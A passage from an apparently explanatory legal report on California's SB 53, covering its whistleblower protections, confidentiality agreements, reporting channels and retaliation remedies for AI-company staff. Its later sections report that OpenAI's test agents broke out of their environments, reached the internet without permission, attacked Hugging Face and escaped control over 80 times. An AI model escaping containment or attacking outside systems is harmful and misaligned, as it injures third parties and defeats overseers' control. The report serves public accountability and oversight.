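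| Who receives the information | Can the company enforce the contract? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | No | Section 1107.1(a) protects the report |
| The employee's manager | No | Section 1107.1(a) protects the report, and a manager is not a third party |
| The employee's own lawyer | Probably not | SB 53 does not list lawyers, but federal trade secret law protects confidential disclosures to them, and a court is unlikely to punish someone for seeking legal advice |
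| A journalist | Probably | Neither section 1107.1 nor section 1102.5 protects the disclosure |
| An outside evaluator | Yes, unless the company consented | The evaluator is not a protected recipient |

An outside evaluator is the hardest case because the company may have hired it to examine the same model. An employee who works with evaluators is allowed to tell them some things but may not have written consent to share each fact. OpenAI's rules on sensitive information were at issue when it dismissed three researchers in October 2026, partly over work with an outside evaluator, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

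The employee should also limit what the report contains. A test log and the relevant page of the framework would show the Attorney General that the company cut the test short. If the employee also attached the model's weights, the company could argue that the weights revealed no violation and that the contract still protected them.

If the employee tells a journalist only that managers "do not take safety seriously", the statement reveals no confidential information but probably still breaches the non-disparagement term. SB 53 does not stop the company from enforcing that term.

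### Other laws that limit secrecy

An employee who discloses a trade secret can be sued under trade secret law even without having signed a contract. A federal law, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), gives individuals immunity under both federal and state trade secret law if they disclose the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers disclosure in a court document filed under seal.

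This immunity is wider than SB 53 because it also covers former employees and contractors. Employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy that explains it, in any contract about confidential information that they sign with an employee, contractor or consultant. An employer that omits this notice cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees if it later sues that person under the federal trade secret law.

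The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that involve no suspected breach of law. Suppose a covered employee sends the Attorney General secret test results showing that a model could cause a catastrophe, although the company has broken no law. SB 53 stops the company from enforcing its contract, but section 1833(b) does not block a trade secret lawsuit. The employee could argue that the lawsuit is retaliation under SB 53, but a federal claim might survive because state law cannot override federal law. The employee would have a stronger defence if the results revealed a breach, such as a misleading public statement.

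SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Stifled Whistleblower Reports to SEC, Letter Warns* (2024) describes this as the rule that OpenAI allegedly broke. The word "impede" is broader than SB 53's "prevents", and the rule also protects former employees and contractors. It applies to private companies, such as Monolith. Because the rule covers only reports about securities violations, it would protect an employee who told the SEC that a company lied to investors about its safety tests, but not one who reported only that the tests were inadequate.

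Federal labour law protects most private-sector employees when they act together over pay or working conditions, but excludes supervisors and independent contractors. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer broke the law merely by offering workers severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The Board had taken a more lenient view in 2020 and could do so again as its membership changes. A joint letter complaining that managers punish people for raising safety concerns fits this law fairly well because it concerns how the company treats its staff, but one researcher's warning that a model could help someone make a pathogen does not.

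California also restricts secrecy in settlements. Under section 1001 of the Code of Civil Procedure, parties who settle a lawsuit or agency complaint about harassment, discrimination or related retaliation cannot agree to hide the facts, although they can keep the amount secret. A dispute about AI safety does not obviously fall into these categories, so a developer could settle an SB 53 retaliation claim on condition that the employee never discusses it with the press.

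Section 12964.5 of the Government Code is broader. It requires a non-disparagement clause in an ordinary separation agreement to include a statement that the employee can still discuss harassment, discrimination "or any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful". It does not limit whom the employee can tell, so a departing employee might rely on it to tell a journalist about a breach of SB 53. The developer would answer that the section belongs to California's employment discrimination law and protects discussion of unlawful acts "in the workplace", and that skipping model tests may not count as such an act. The section also allows employers to protect trade secrets.

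### Current agreements

*The Washington Post* reviewed a contract and reported on 3 November 2026 that Google DeepMind staff in Britain had agreed never to criticise Google publicly, even after leaving. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), the dispute grew after Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned in October over Google's military AI work. She disregarded the lifetime ban and told the BBC about it. Colleagues then found similar clauses in their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion about them.

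A Google executive told staff that the company does not apply the ban to former employees, and Google has changed its contracts for new hires. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* says Google removed the agreement from new contracts. Radar Digital reports a narrower change, in which Google removed only the part that continued after employment ended. If Radar Digital is right, new hires may still be unable to criticise Google while they work there. Google has not changed the older contracts or disclosed how many people signed them.

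SB 53 probably does not help these employees, because they work in London. British law voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a legally protected disclosure, and a disclosure about a danger to health or safety can qualify even if nobody has broken the law. But Radar Digital notes that this protection has conditions and does not cover all public criticism. It is unclear whether Google's employees in California signed similar terms.

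At OpenAI, the non-disparagement terms that the company withdrew in 2024 were separate from its confidentiality rules, which remain in its current reporting policy.

Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its RSP that any non-disparagement clause would not stop people from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists. Confidentiality agreements still affected what at least one former employee published. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes working there in 2022 and 2023, but says the choice of memories partly reflects "the spirit of the confidentiality agreements I signed". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who warned publicly about AI, gave up equity to leave Anthropic. That alone does not show that Anthropic used equity to buy silence, since departing employees commonly lose unvested equity.

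In March 2025, Meta enforced the non-disparagement terms of a 2017 severance agreement with a former executive, Sarah Wynn-Williams. It obtained an emergency arbitration order that stopped her from promoting a memoir critical of the company. The case did not concern AI safety, but a Meta researcher who signed similar terms would have reason to take them seriously. xAI's current terms are not publicly known.

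### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. If an employee publishes details of a security flaw before the company fixes it, attackers can exploit it. Trade secret law protects only information that a company takes reasonable measures to keep secret, so a company that stopped asking employees for confidentiality could lose trade secret protection for its training methods.

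Several provisions of SB 53 reflect these concerns. Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted version for five years. State officials must strongly consider similar risks before passing an employee's report to other parts of government.

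These arguments support nondisclosure agreements much better than non-disparagement agreements. A company can bar employees from publishing its model weights without also barring them from saying its safety team is too small. They also do little to justify blocking confidential reports to the Attorney General, so SB 53 can protect those reports without making everything public.

Critics object that companies also use confidentiality to hide their failures. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) says that OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The three argue that companies regulating themselves will share what suits them and hide the rest. Secrecy about an unpatched flaw is easier to defend than secrecy about an attack that has already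 happened, though a company may need time to investigate before it can describe the attack accurately.

Critics also object that a clause can silence people even when no court would enforce it. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a DeepMind employee's comment, reported by the *Post*, that if the ban is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people". Google's promise not to use the ban makes that motive less certain, but an employee has to decide whether to trust a promise that is not in the contract.

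Even a small risk of enforcement can be expensive. If a former employee has $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 5% chance that a court would let the company take it, speaking out has an expected cost of $100,000 before legal fees. OpenAI's threat could have deterred former employees from speaking out in this way even if the company never cancelled any equity. A written release from the old clause would remove most of this risk, and Google could give one to its existing staff without revealing any secrets.

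## Reports to the government, and remedies for retaliation

SB 53 gives an employee who suffers retaliation considerable help in court, but it puts almost no duty on the state to act on the employee's report.

### What happens to a report

Suppose the employee who reported the shortened biological weapons test gets nothing useful from the company's monthly updates and calls the Attorney General on 20 July.

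Section 1107.1(c) lets covered employees use a whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already ran for all industries. The California Department of Industrial Relations lists the number, 1-800-952-5225, in its notice of whistleblowers' rights. Under section 1102.7, which governs the hotline (FindLaw, *California Code, Labor Code*, 2026), people can call about possible breaches of state or federal law, or about a company's breach of its fiduciary duties to shareholders, investors or employees. Under SB 53, covered employees can also call about catastrophic dangers even when no law has been broken.

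The Attorney General must refer each call to "the appropriate government authority" for review and possible investigation. A call about the shortened test would presumably go to the Attorney General's own lawyers, since only the Attorney General can sue a developer for breaking its framework. The appropriate authority is harder to identify when a danger breaks no rule. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the Office of Emergency Services lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

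During the initial review, the Attorney General and any agency that receives the call must keep its contents confidential, including the names of the caller and the employer. Section 1102.7 sets no confidentiality rule after that review. SB 53 also lets the Attorney General send a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The Attorney General must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security, but the Act does not mention the risk to the employee. The omission is odd, because the Act requires the Attorney General to protect employees' confidentiality in an annual report about these disclosures. Section 1102.7 does not require callers to give their names, so an employee worried about being identified can withhold theirs.

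The Act exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests but does not mention reports by other employees. If the marketing manager from the earlier example reported a false safety announcement, the state would need another ground to withhold the report, such as the exemption for investigative files.

Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.7 requires the state to acknowledge a report, give updates or tell the employee that it has closed the matter. The company has a greater duty to keep the employee informed than the Attorney General does. An employee who wants both an outside investigation and regular updates can report to the company and the Attorney General at the same time.

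### Whether the state must act

The Institute observes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law. A covered employee could therefore make a protected report that a model is likely to help someone release a pathogen, and the Attorney General could lawfully take no action.

The Act also lets the Attorney General choose whether to sue over breaches that carry the $1 million penalties. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that developers submit, but has no similar requirement for reports from employees.

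Some discretion is unavoidable because a prosecutor cannot pursue every complaint, and a court needs a legal rule to enforce. A report of danger can still be useful, since the Attorney General could warn an agency that is able to respond or ask the developer about the model. A materially false answer from the developer about the catastrophic risk could itself breach SB 53.

### The annual report

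The Act requires the Attorney General to submit an annual report to the Legislature and the Governor, "beginning January 1, 2027", with anonymised and aggregated information about the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The same section sets a deadline of "on or before" that date for the Department of Technology's recommendations. Because the wording differs, the Attorney General's first report could arguably come later in 2027.

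This report should contain the first official figures on how employees have used the law. The figures will be incomplete because the office only has to count reports from covered employees that it has reviewed. Reports made inside a company will not appear unless they also reached the state.

A low number of reports to the office will be as hard to interpret as a low number to a company's own channel. If the office reviewed only one or two reports in 2026, it may have to leave out what they were about and which company they concerned to avoid identifying anyone. The Act also requires the office to omit details that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

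### What the Attorney General's office has prepared

*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by the lawyers Hirst and Hossain, reported that after SB 53 passed, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In February 2026, according to the blog The Criterion AI, Bonta said his office was "beefing up" its expertise through a new AI programme. Legislators were considering a bill that would require such a programme. It is not publicly known whether anyone in the programme handles employees' reports, and the office has not published a procedure specifically for SB 53 disclosures.

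Employees may not bother to report to officials who lack the expertise to understand them. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand and act on their concerns. They give no sample size, and people who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Even so, the unanimous result is a bad sign for a law that relies on these employees to come forward.

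In an early allegation under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the Act when it released the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it. The watchdog replied that if OpenAI's rules were unclear, the company should have clarified them before the release, according to Fortune (2026). The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. An employee who reports a breach may get the same answer and not learn whether the state took the report seriously unless the state sues.

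### The suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its models' attack on Hugging Face. He had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. His office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law.

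California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. The state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

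OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the office (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

Little in the case points to a whistleblower. The figure of 80 came from OpenAI. In the introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state's lawyers object that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered their subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. They would have had less reason to object if an insider had given them a complete list. They quote current and former OpenAI employees once, on the risk of a "catastrophic and irreversible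 loss of control", but as a general warning about AI rather than evidence about the attack. The office may still have had a confidential source, whom it would have good reason not to mention.

The complaint's caption and introduction do not mention SB 53. The caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. A breach of SB 53 could still count as an "unlawful" practice, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. But the penalty Xinhua reports, $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, comes from the Unfair Competition Law. The state would have to prove 400 such violations against a single defendant to match one maximum penalty under SB 53.

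The choice of laws fits Pho's report that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, and it may also help future whistleblowers. If failing to disclose a loss of control can violate the Unfair Competition Law, any employee with reasonable cause to believe that such a violation occurred can report it under section 1102.5, without estimating casualties or proving that they are a covered employee. And if a court accepts that unsafe testing is a public nuisance, the Attorney General could act on some dangers that no specific AI rule forbids. OpenAI will probably contest both theories, and a final ruling could take years.

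Fifteen attorneys general, not including California's, asked OpenAI to protect staff from retaliation for reporting unlawful or harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Their letter did not give those employees any new right to sue.

### Federal and European routes

The SEC can act if a company misled its investors about safety. If a model is dangerous but the company has made no false statement, a whistleblower has no obvious federal agency to report to.

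The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the federal bill that Luskin prefers to SB 53, remains a proposal. In January 2026, CEB contrasted SB 53 with "stalled federal proposals". If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might use the whistleblowing channel of the European Union's AI Office if they cannot find an equally expert office at home. SB 53 does not protect reports to foreign regulators, so it is safer to report to California's Attorney General first. The law would protect that report, but the company could still try to punish the employee for the one to the AI Office.

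### Proving retaliation

Employees can sue over retaliation themselves, but only the Attorney General can sue over a breach of the transparency duties, as The National Law Review points out. The employee in the example therefore cannot ask a court to make the company run the other 140 tasks. If the company dismisses the employee for reporting the problem, they can challenge the dismissal.

Suppose the state's lawyers write to the company on 3 August and ask how many tasks it ran. The manager who stopped the test then writes to a colleague, "Only two people could have told them." On 24 August the company dismisses the employee, saying that in May the employee copied test logs to a personal laptop, which the security policy forbids.

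The employee must first prove by a "preponderance of the evidence" that the report was a contributing factor in the dismissal, meaning that it was more likely than not one of the reasons, even if not the main one. The employee can point to the three weeks between the state's letter and the dismissal, an excellent performance review in the spring, and the manager's message.

The message is especially useful because it shows that the manager suspected who had made the report. Without it, the company could argue that it did not know who had called and so could not have punished them for calling. Employees who use the anonymous channel face the same difficulty, because anonymity makes retaliation less likely but also harder to prove. Keeping the case number and a copy of the report can help them show later that they wrote it.

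If the employee proves that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". In California, this standard means that the company must show its claim is highly probable. Suppose company records show that five other employees copied files to personal devices in the past year. The company dismissed one, who had taken model weights, and warned the other four.

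A jury might think there was a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed the employee over the laptop alone. The company would then win under the ordinary standard but lose under this one. The result would probably be different if the company had dismissed all five of the others and begun investigating the laptop in May, before the employee called anyone. The company could then win even if the manager was also glad to be rid of a whistleblower.

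The case is harder if the employee copied the logs in July to show them to the Attorney General. The company would say it punished the copying, not the report. The employee would answer that a reason so closely tied to the report is not "independent". A court would probably look at whether the employee took only what they needed for the report. Such disputes are likely at AI companies, where most useful evidence is confidential. OpenAI, for example, cited the handling of sensitive information when it dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

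Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code already sets the same burdens of proof, in nearly the same words, for claims under section 1102.5. The California Supreme Court interpreted section 1102.6 in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson had complained anonymously about his supervisor to the paint company's ethics hotline. The supervisor stayed in charge of him, and the company later dismissed him. The court held that an employee relying on section 1102.6 does not also have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Courts will probably read SB 53 the same way. Employees who are not covered by SB 53 but report a breach of law can rely on the same burdens of proof under section 1102.6.

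### Temporary court orders

A retaliation case can take years, and by then a dismissed researcher may have found another job and lost touch with the work. Section 1107.1(h) lets a covered employee ask a superior court for a temporary order while the case is pending. The order could stop a dismissal that has not yet taken effect or put the employee back on the payroll.

The employee must show "reasonable cause" to believe a violation has occurred, which is much less than proving the case. The manager's message and the timing might be enough. Courts deciding whether to grant a temporary order usually consider how likely the claimant is to win and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. SB 53 provides that appropriate relief "shall" follow once the employee shows reasonable cause, but it also directs the court to grant what is "just and proper", so judges keep some discretion.

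The court must also consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees, meaning the likelihood that the dismissal will deter them from using their rights. In the example, eight people besides the manager knew that the test had stopped early. If they see the company dismiss a colleague three weeks after the state's letter, they may decide to say nothing about the next test. The employee could offer statements from colleagues as evidence of this effect, though the colleagues might be too frightened to give them.

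The developer cannot suspend the order by appealing. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order that requires someone to do something, such as rehire an employee. Without this rule, a developer could refuse to reinstate the researcher until the appeal ended.

Critics of the "layoff shield" worry that employees will use these temporary orders to delay ordinary dismissals. That worry has some basis, because the standard of proof is low. The Act partly addresses it by allowing a developer to discipline or dismiss an employee for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim, even under a temporary order. The difficult cases will be those where the two sides disagree about whether the conduct is related, as with the laptop.

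### Compensation, fees and penalties

An employee who wins a retaliation claim can recover more than a penalty. The Department of Industrial Relations lists reinstatement and lost wages among the remedies under section 1102.5, and SB 53 adds to the remedies available under other state laws. At a frontier developer, the largest loss may be equity. If the invented employee earned $400,000 a year and would have received $3 million in shares over the next three years, the claim for lost equity would be far larger than the one for lost pay.

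The court may also order the developer to pay a successful employee's reasonable legal fees, which makes it easier for an employee to find a lawyer who will wait for payment until the end of the case. But the court can decline to award fees, and an employee who loses gets none. Section 1107.1 does not provide for a fee award to a successful developer.

Section 1102.5 sets a penalty for retaliation of at most $10,000 per violation, which the Institute calls meagre beside the $1 million limit for other breaches of SB 53. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes. The penalty may not apply to every covered employee. Someone who reported a catastrophic danger but no breach of law might be able to claim only under section 1107.1, which sets no penalty. The Institute acknowledges that a lawsuit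 for damages is the more serious deterrent.

### If a company has no anonymous channel

The $1 million penalty in section 22757.15 of the Business and Professions Code applies when a large developer does one of four things:

- fails to publish or send a document that the Act requires
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

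The $1 million penalty covers only the duties in the Business and Professions Code. It does not apply to retaliation, or to failure to provide an anonymous channel, send monthly updates, inform directors every quarter or notify employees of their rights, because the Legislature put the rules on all of these in the Labor Code.

A covered employee could probably sue a developer for not having an anonymous reporting channel, because section 1107.1 allows attorney's fees for a successful suit over any "violation of this section" and lets courts order a developer to comply. But the employee would normally have to sue under their own name, losing the anonymity the channel is meant to protect. The Attorney General could instead treat the missing channel as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, the statute used against OpenAI in November.

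| Breach | Who can sue | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A large developer skips a test that its framework promises | Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger | The covered employee | Court orders, compensation and legal fees |
| Retaliation for reporting a breach of law | Any employee who suffers it | The same, plus a penalty of up to $10,000 |
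| No anonymous channel or monthly updates | Probably a covered employee, and perhaps the Attorney General | A court order, and perhaps $2,500 per violation |

A developer could expose itself to the larger penalty by promising the channel in its framework. Every framework must describe the company's internal governance practices for carrying out its risk procedures, and a reporting channel fits under that heading. Suppose a company promises in its framework that any employee may report a breach of the framework anonymously and get an answer within 30 days. If the company never sets up the channel, it has failed to comply with its own framework, and section 22757.15 makes no exception for promises about whistleblowing. A public claim that the channel was working could also be a prohibited false statement.

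The company might argue that a framework is legally a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that a reporting channel is an employment matter. This argument is weak if the company put the channel in the framework as a safeguard. A vague promise, such as "We encourage employees to raise concerns," would protect the company better because it would be very hard to break.

Developers have an incentive to say little about their internal reporting channels, because a developer that describes its channel in detail risks $1 million penalties that a less open competitor avoids. A developer could also delete a promise about its channel later, although it would have to justify a material change publicly. The Legislature could remove the incentive by adding the channel to the list in section 22757.15.

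### Private penalty suits and arbitration

California's Private Attorneys General Act may let employees seek penalties if a developer has no anonymous reporting channel. The Act allows workers to sue on the state's behalf over many breaches of the Labor Code, after notifying the state and the employer. Where the Code sets no specific penalty, the usual amount is $100 per affected employee for each pay period. If a developer with 300 covered employees, paid every two weeks, had no channel for a year, the total could reach $780,000. The state would keep 65% and the employees would share the rest.

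That is a theoretical maximum, which courts can reduce and which 2024 amendments capped for employers that took reasonable steps to comply. The law also excludes most breaches of posting and notice duties, so it probably would not help employees whose company never told them about their rights. Its use against a developer that lacks a reporting channel is untested. If such a claim succeeded, the developer could face far more than the $10,000 penalty, without the Attorney General having to act.

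An arbitration clause could matter more to a dismissed employee. Many American employers require new staff to agree that a private arbitrator, not a court, will decide any dispute. SB 53 does not forbid these clauses, and federal law would probably override it if it did. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bans them for corporate fraud whistleblowers, which it can do because it is a federal law.

An arbitrator would have to apply the same burdens of proof and could award the same compensation. The employee could still ask a court for a temporary order if an award would come too late to be useful. The Attorney General has not signed the employee's contract, so the arbitration clause would not limit a suit by the state. The main loss would be to other employees, because arbitration is usually private and sets no binding precedent. An arbitrator could decide that a particular engineer was a covered employee,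 or that copying files for the state was not a legitimate reason for dismissal, and engineers at other companies might never find out.

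## Safety warnings by employees in 2026

Since SB 53 took effect, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have raised safety concerns in emails to executives, in public posts and before a city council. None is known to have used an anonymous channel, and several made disclosures that the Act does not protect because of who received them.

| Who raised the concern | Who received it | Covered employee? | Protected recipient? |
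|---|---|---|---|
| Two OpenAI employees | Top executives, and later *The New York Times* | Possibly | Executives yes, newspaper no |
| OpenAI staff worried about security | Company leaders and the board, starting before late 2022 | Some of them, on the broad reading | Leaders yes, board probably |
| Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic | The public, and later the New York City Council | Unclear | No |
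| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic | The public | Very probably | No |

### The emails before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives to say the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. *The New York Times* saw the messages and described them on 29 September in a story that Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The two employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

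OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes all safety concerns seriously and has dedicated internal channels for reporting them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story. He added that OpenAI had slowed some of its research and needed to improve its safety work faster.

OpenAI's technical report on the attack gives the employees some support. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the test could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The people who saw these warnings did not stop the tests. It is unclear whether the emails concerned these tests.

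The two employees spoke to the newspaper anonymously, so outsiders cannot check whether they were covered employees. If they ran or supervised the tests, they very probably were, because watching for a model that escapes control helps manage the risk of a critical safety incident. An engineer from another team who happened to notice the problem would have a weaker claim to coverage.

The executives were probably among the recipients the law covers, since top executives normally have authority over everyone below them. 杨 reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the daily decisions about security. An email to Stuckey would probably qualify even if the sender worked in a different department, because Stuckey is likely a covered employee with authority to correct the problem.

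It is less clear whether the law protected the subject of the emails. Poor monitoring is not in itself a catastrophic danger, and the later attack does not prove that the employees had reason to expect one. According to Pho, SB 53 did not cover even the attack. The employees would have a stronger claim to protection if they had reported a breach of OpenAI's framework. The Act requires a large developer's framework to address the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight. If OpenAI had promised monitoring in its framework that the tests lacked, the emails reported a breach of law, and section 1102.5 would protect the employees who sent them, whatever their jobs were.

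All this assumes the employees wrote in 2026, but "months before" July could also mean late 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

### What the anonymous channel might have changed

The employees emailed executives directly, which the Act protects but barely regulates. The duties to send monthly updates and to inform directors every quarter apply only to reports made through the anonymous channel. If one of the employees had sent the same warning through OpenAI's Integrity Line in February, the company would have had to share it with its directors by 30 June, about three weeks before the attack became public. The directors could then have overruled the executives, though they might have agreed with them.

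The company's own review might have achieved less. Under OpenAI's policy, the Compliance team could have treated the warning as an AI safety concern and checked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. The top executives had read the warning before deciding to go ahead, so Compliance could have found nothing wrong with the process and closed the matter.

By September, the two employees had also spoken to the *Times* without OpenAI's permission. Neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects disclosures to the press. The leak would not remove any protection their emails already had, but OpenAI could cite it as a separate reason to dismiss the employees. For now, their main protection is the newspaper's promise not to name them.

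### Earlier security warnings at OpenAI

Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security, according to the Reuters story, which AsiaOne carried on 4 November as *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026).

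The employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology fairly easily. The company kept most of its code in a single repository, and anyone with access could read the technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly.

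OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the main repository does not contain model weights. Its spokesperson Elana Widmann said the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in security.

An arrest in October made the complaints more credible. Federal agents charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, the engineer had also used a staff AI tool to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. No court has ruled on these allegations, but they describe the kind of insider access that employees had warned about.

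Most of these warnings probably came before 2026, so SB 53 would not have applied to them. Today, an employee who helps protect model weights would be covered on the broad reading, and would have a strong claim to protection for reporting that the company had broken its framework's commitments on securing the weights. A complaint only that too many colleagues can read the code may not reveal a broken commitment or a catastrophic danger, even if a foreign government could learn a lot from the code.

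A company's top leaders are protected recipients, and the board probably is too, since it has authority over the whole company. An individual director's status is less certain, because a director acting alone usually has no authority over staff.

In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive at OpenAI, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. The move came after the attack on Hugging Face, which probably did more to prompt it than years of internal warnings had.

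### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on 8 September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

News reports and politicians called Coxon a whistleblower, but his posts probably do not meet the law's definition of a protected report. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes him as a pretraining researcher. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training a model. Someone in that job might remove dangerous material from the training data to manage risk, but it is not publicly known whether Coxon had such duties. He could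 also have trouble relying on the Act because he is a former employee.

It is also uncertain whether the Act covers the subject of Coxon's warning. Human extinction exceeds the threshold of 50 casualties, but the Act requires a "specific" danger that the developer has created. Coxon mainly blamed competition between companies, and he did not identify a particular model, test or broken promise in the reported posts. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually have to.

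Coxon would have less difficulty showing that his belief was reasonable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger thought the company was doing what it could, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, which means ensuring that AI far more capable than humans acts as people intend. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that AI could cause human extinction within the next few years.

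The clearest obstacle to protection is that SB 53 does not cover posts to the public. Coxon would have had an arguable claim to protection if he had sent the same text to California's Attorney General the day before he resigned. Hubinger still works at Anthropic and is very probably a covered employee, but for the same reason, section 1107.1 would probably not have helped if Anthropic had punished Hubinger for the post. There is no sign that it did.

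Even a protected report would have brought Coxon little benefit, because the Act provides remedies for retaliation and he resigned by choice. He told Mills that he left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. A court can order a developer to compensate an employee for equity lost through an unlawful dismissal, but not for equity the employee gave up in order to speak.

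It is not publicly known whether Coxon first raised his concerns inside Anthropic, openly or anonymously. The company's published channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy would have suited his concerns poorly, since he did not allege a breach. The general forum for suggesting improvements would have suited them better, but a suggestion there would probably not have persuaded the company to leave the race.

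### How Anthropic responded

Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press when Coxon resigned. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a few days later, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but also published a plan to keep building. Izaguirre (2026) reported in *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* that Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said AI development needed to slow down.

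Coxon's unprotected posts therefore seem to have had more effect within a week than the OpenAI employees' emails had in months. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. But the comparison is not entirely fair. Coxon wrote after the Hugging Face attack, when the public was already worried, and the executives could agree with him without committing themselves to anything. A senior Democrat on a congressional committee told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A confidential report with test results attached would avoid that problem, but the public might never hear of it.

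### Testimony in New York

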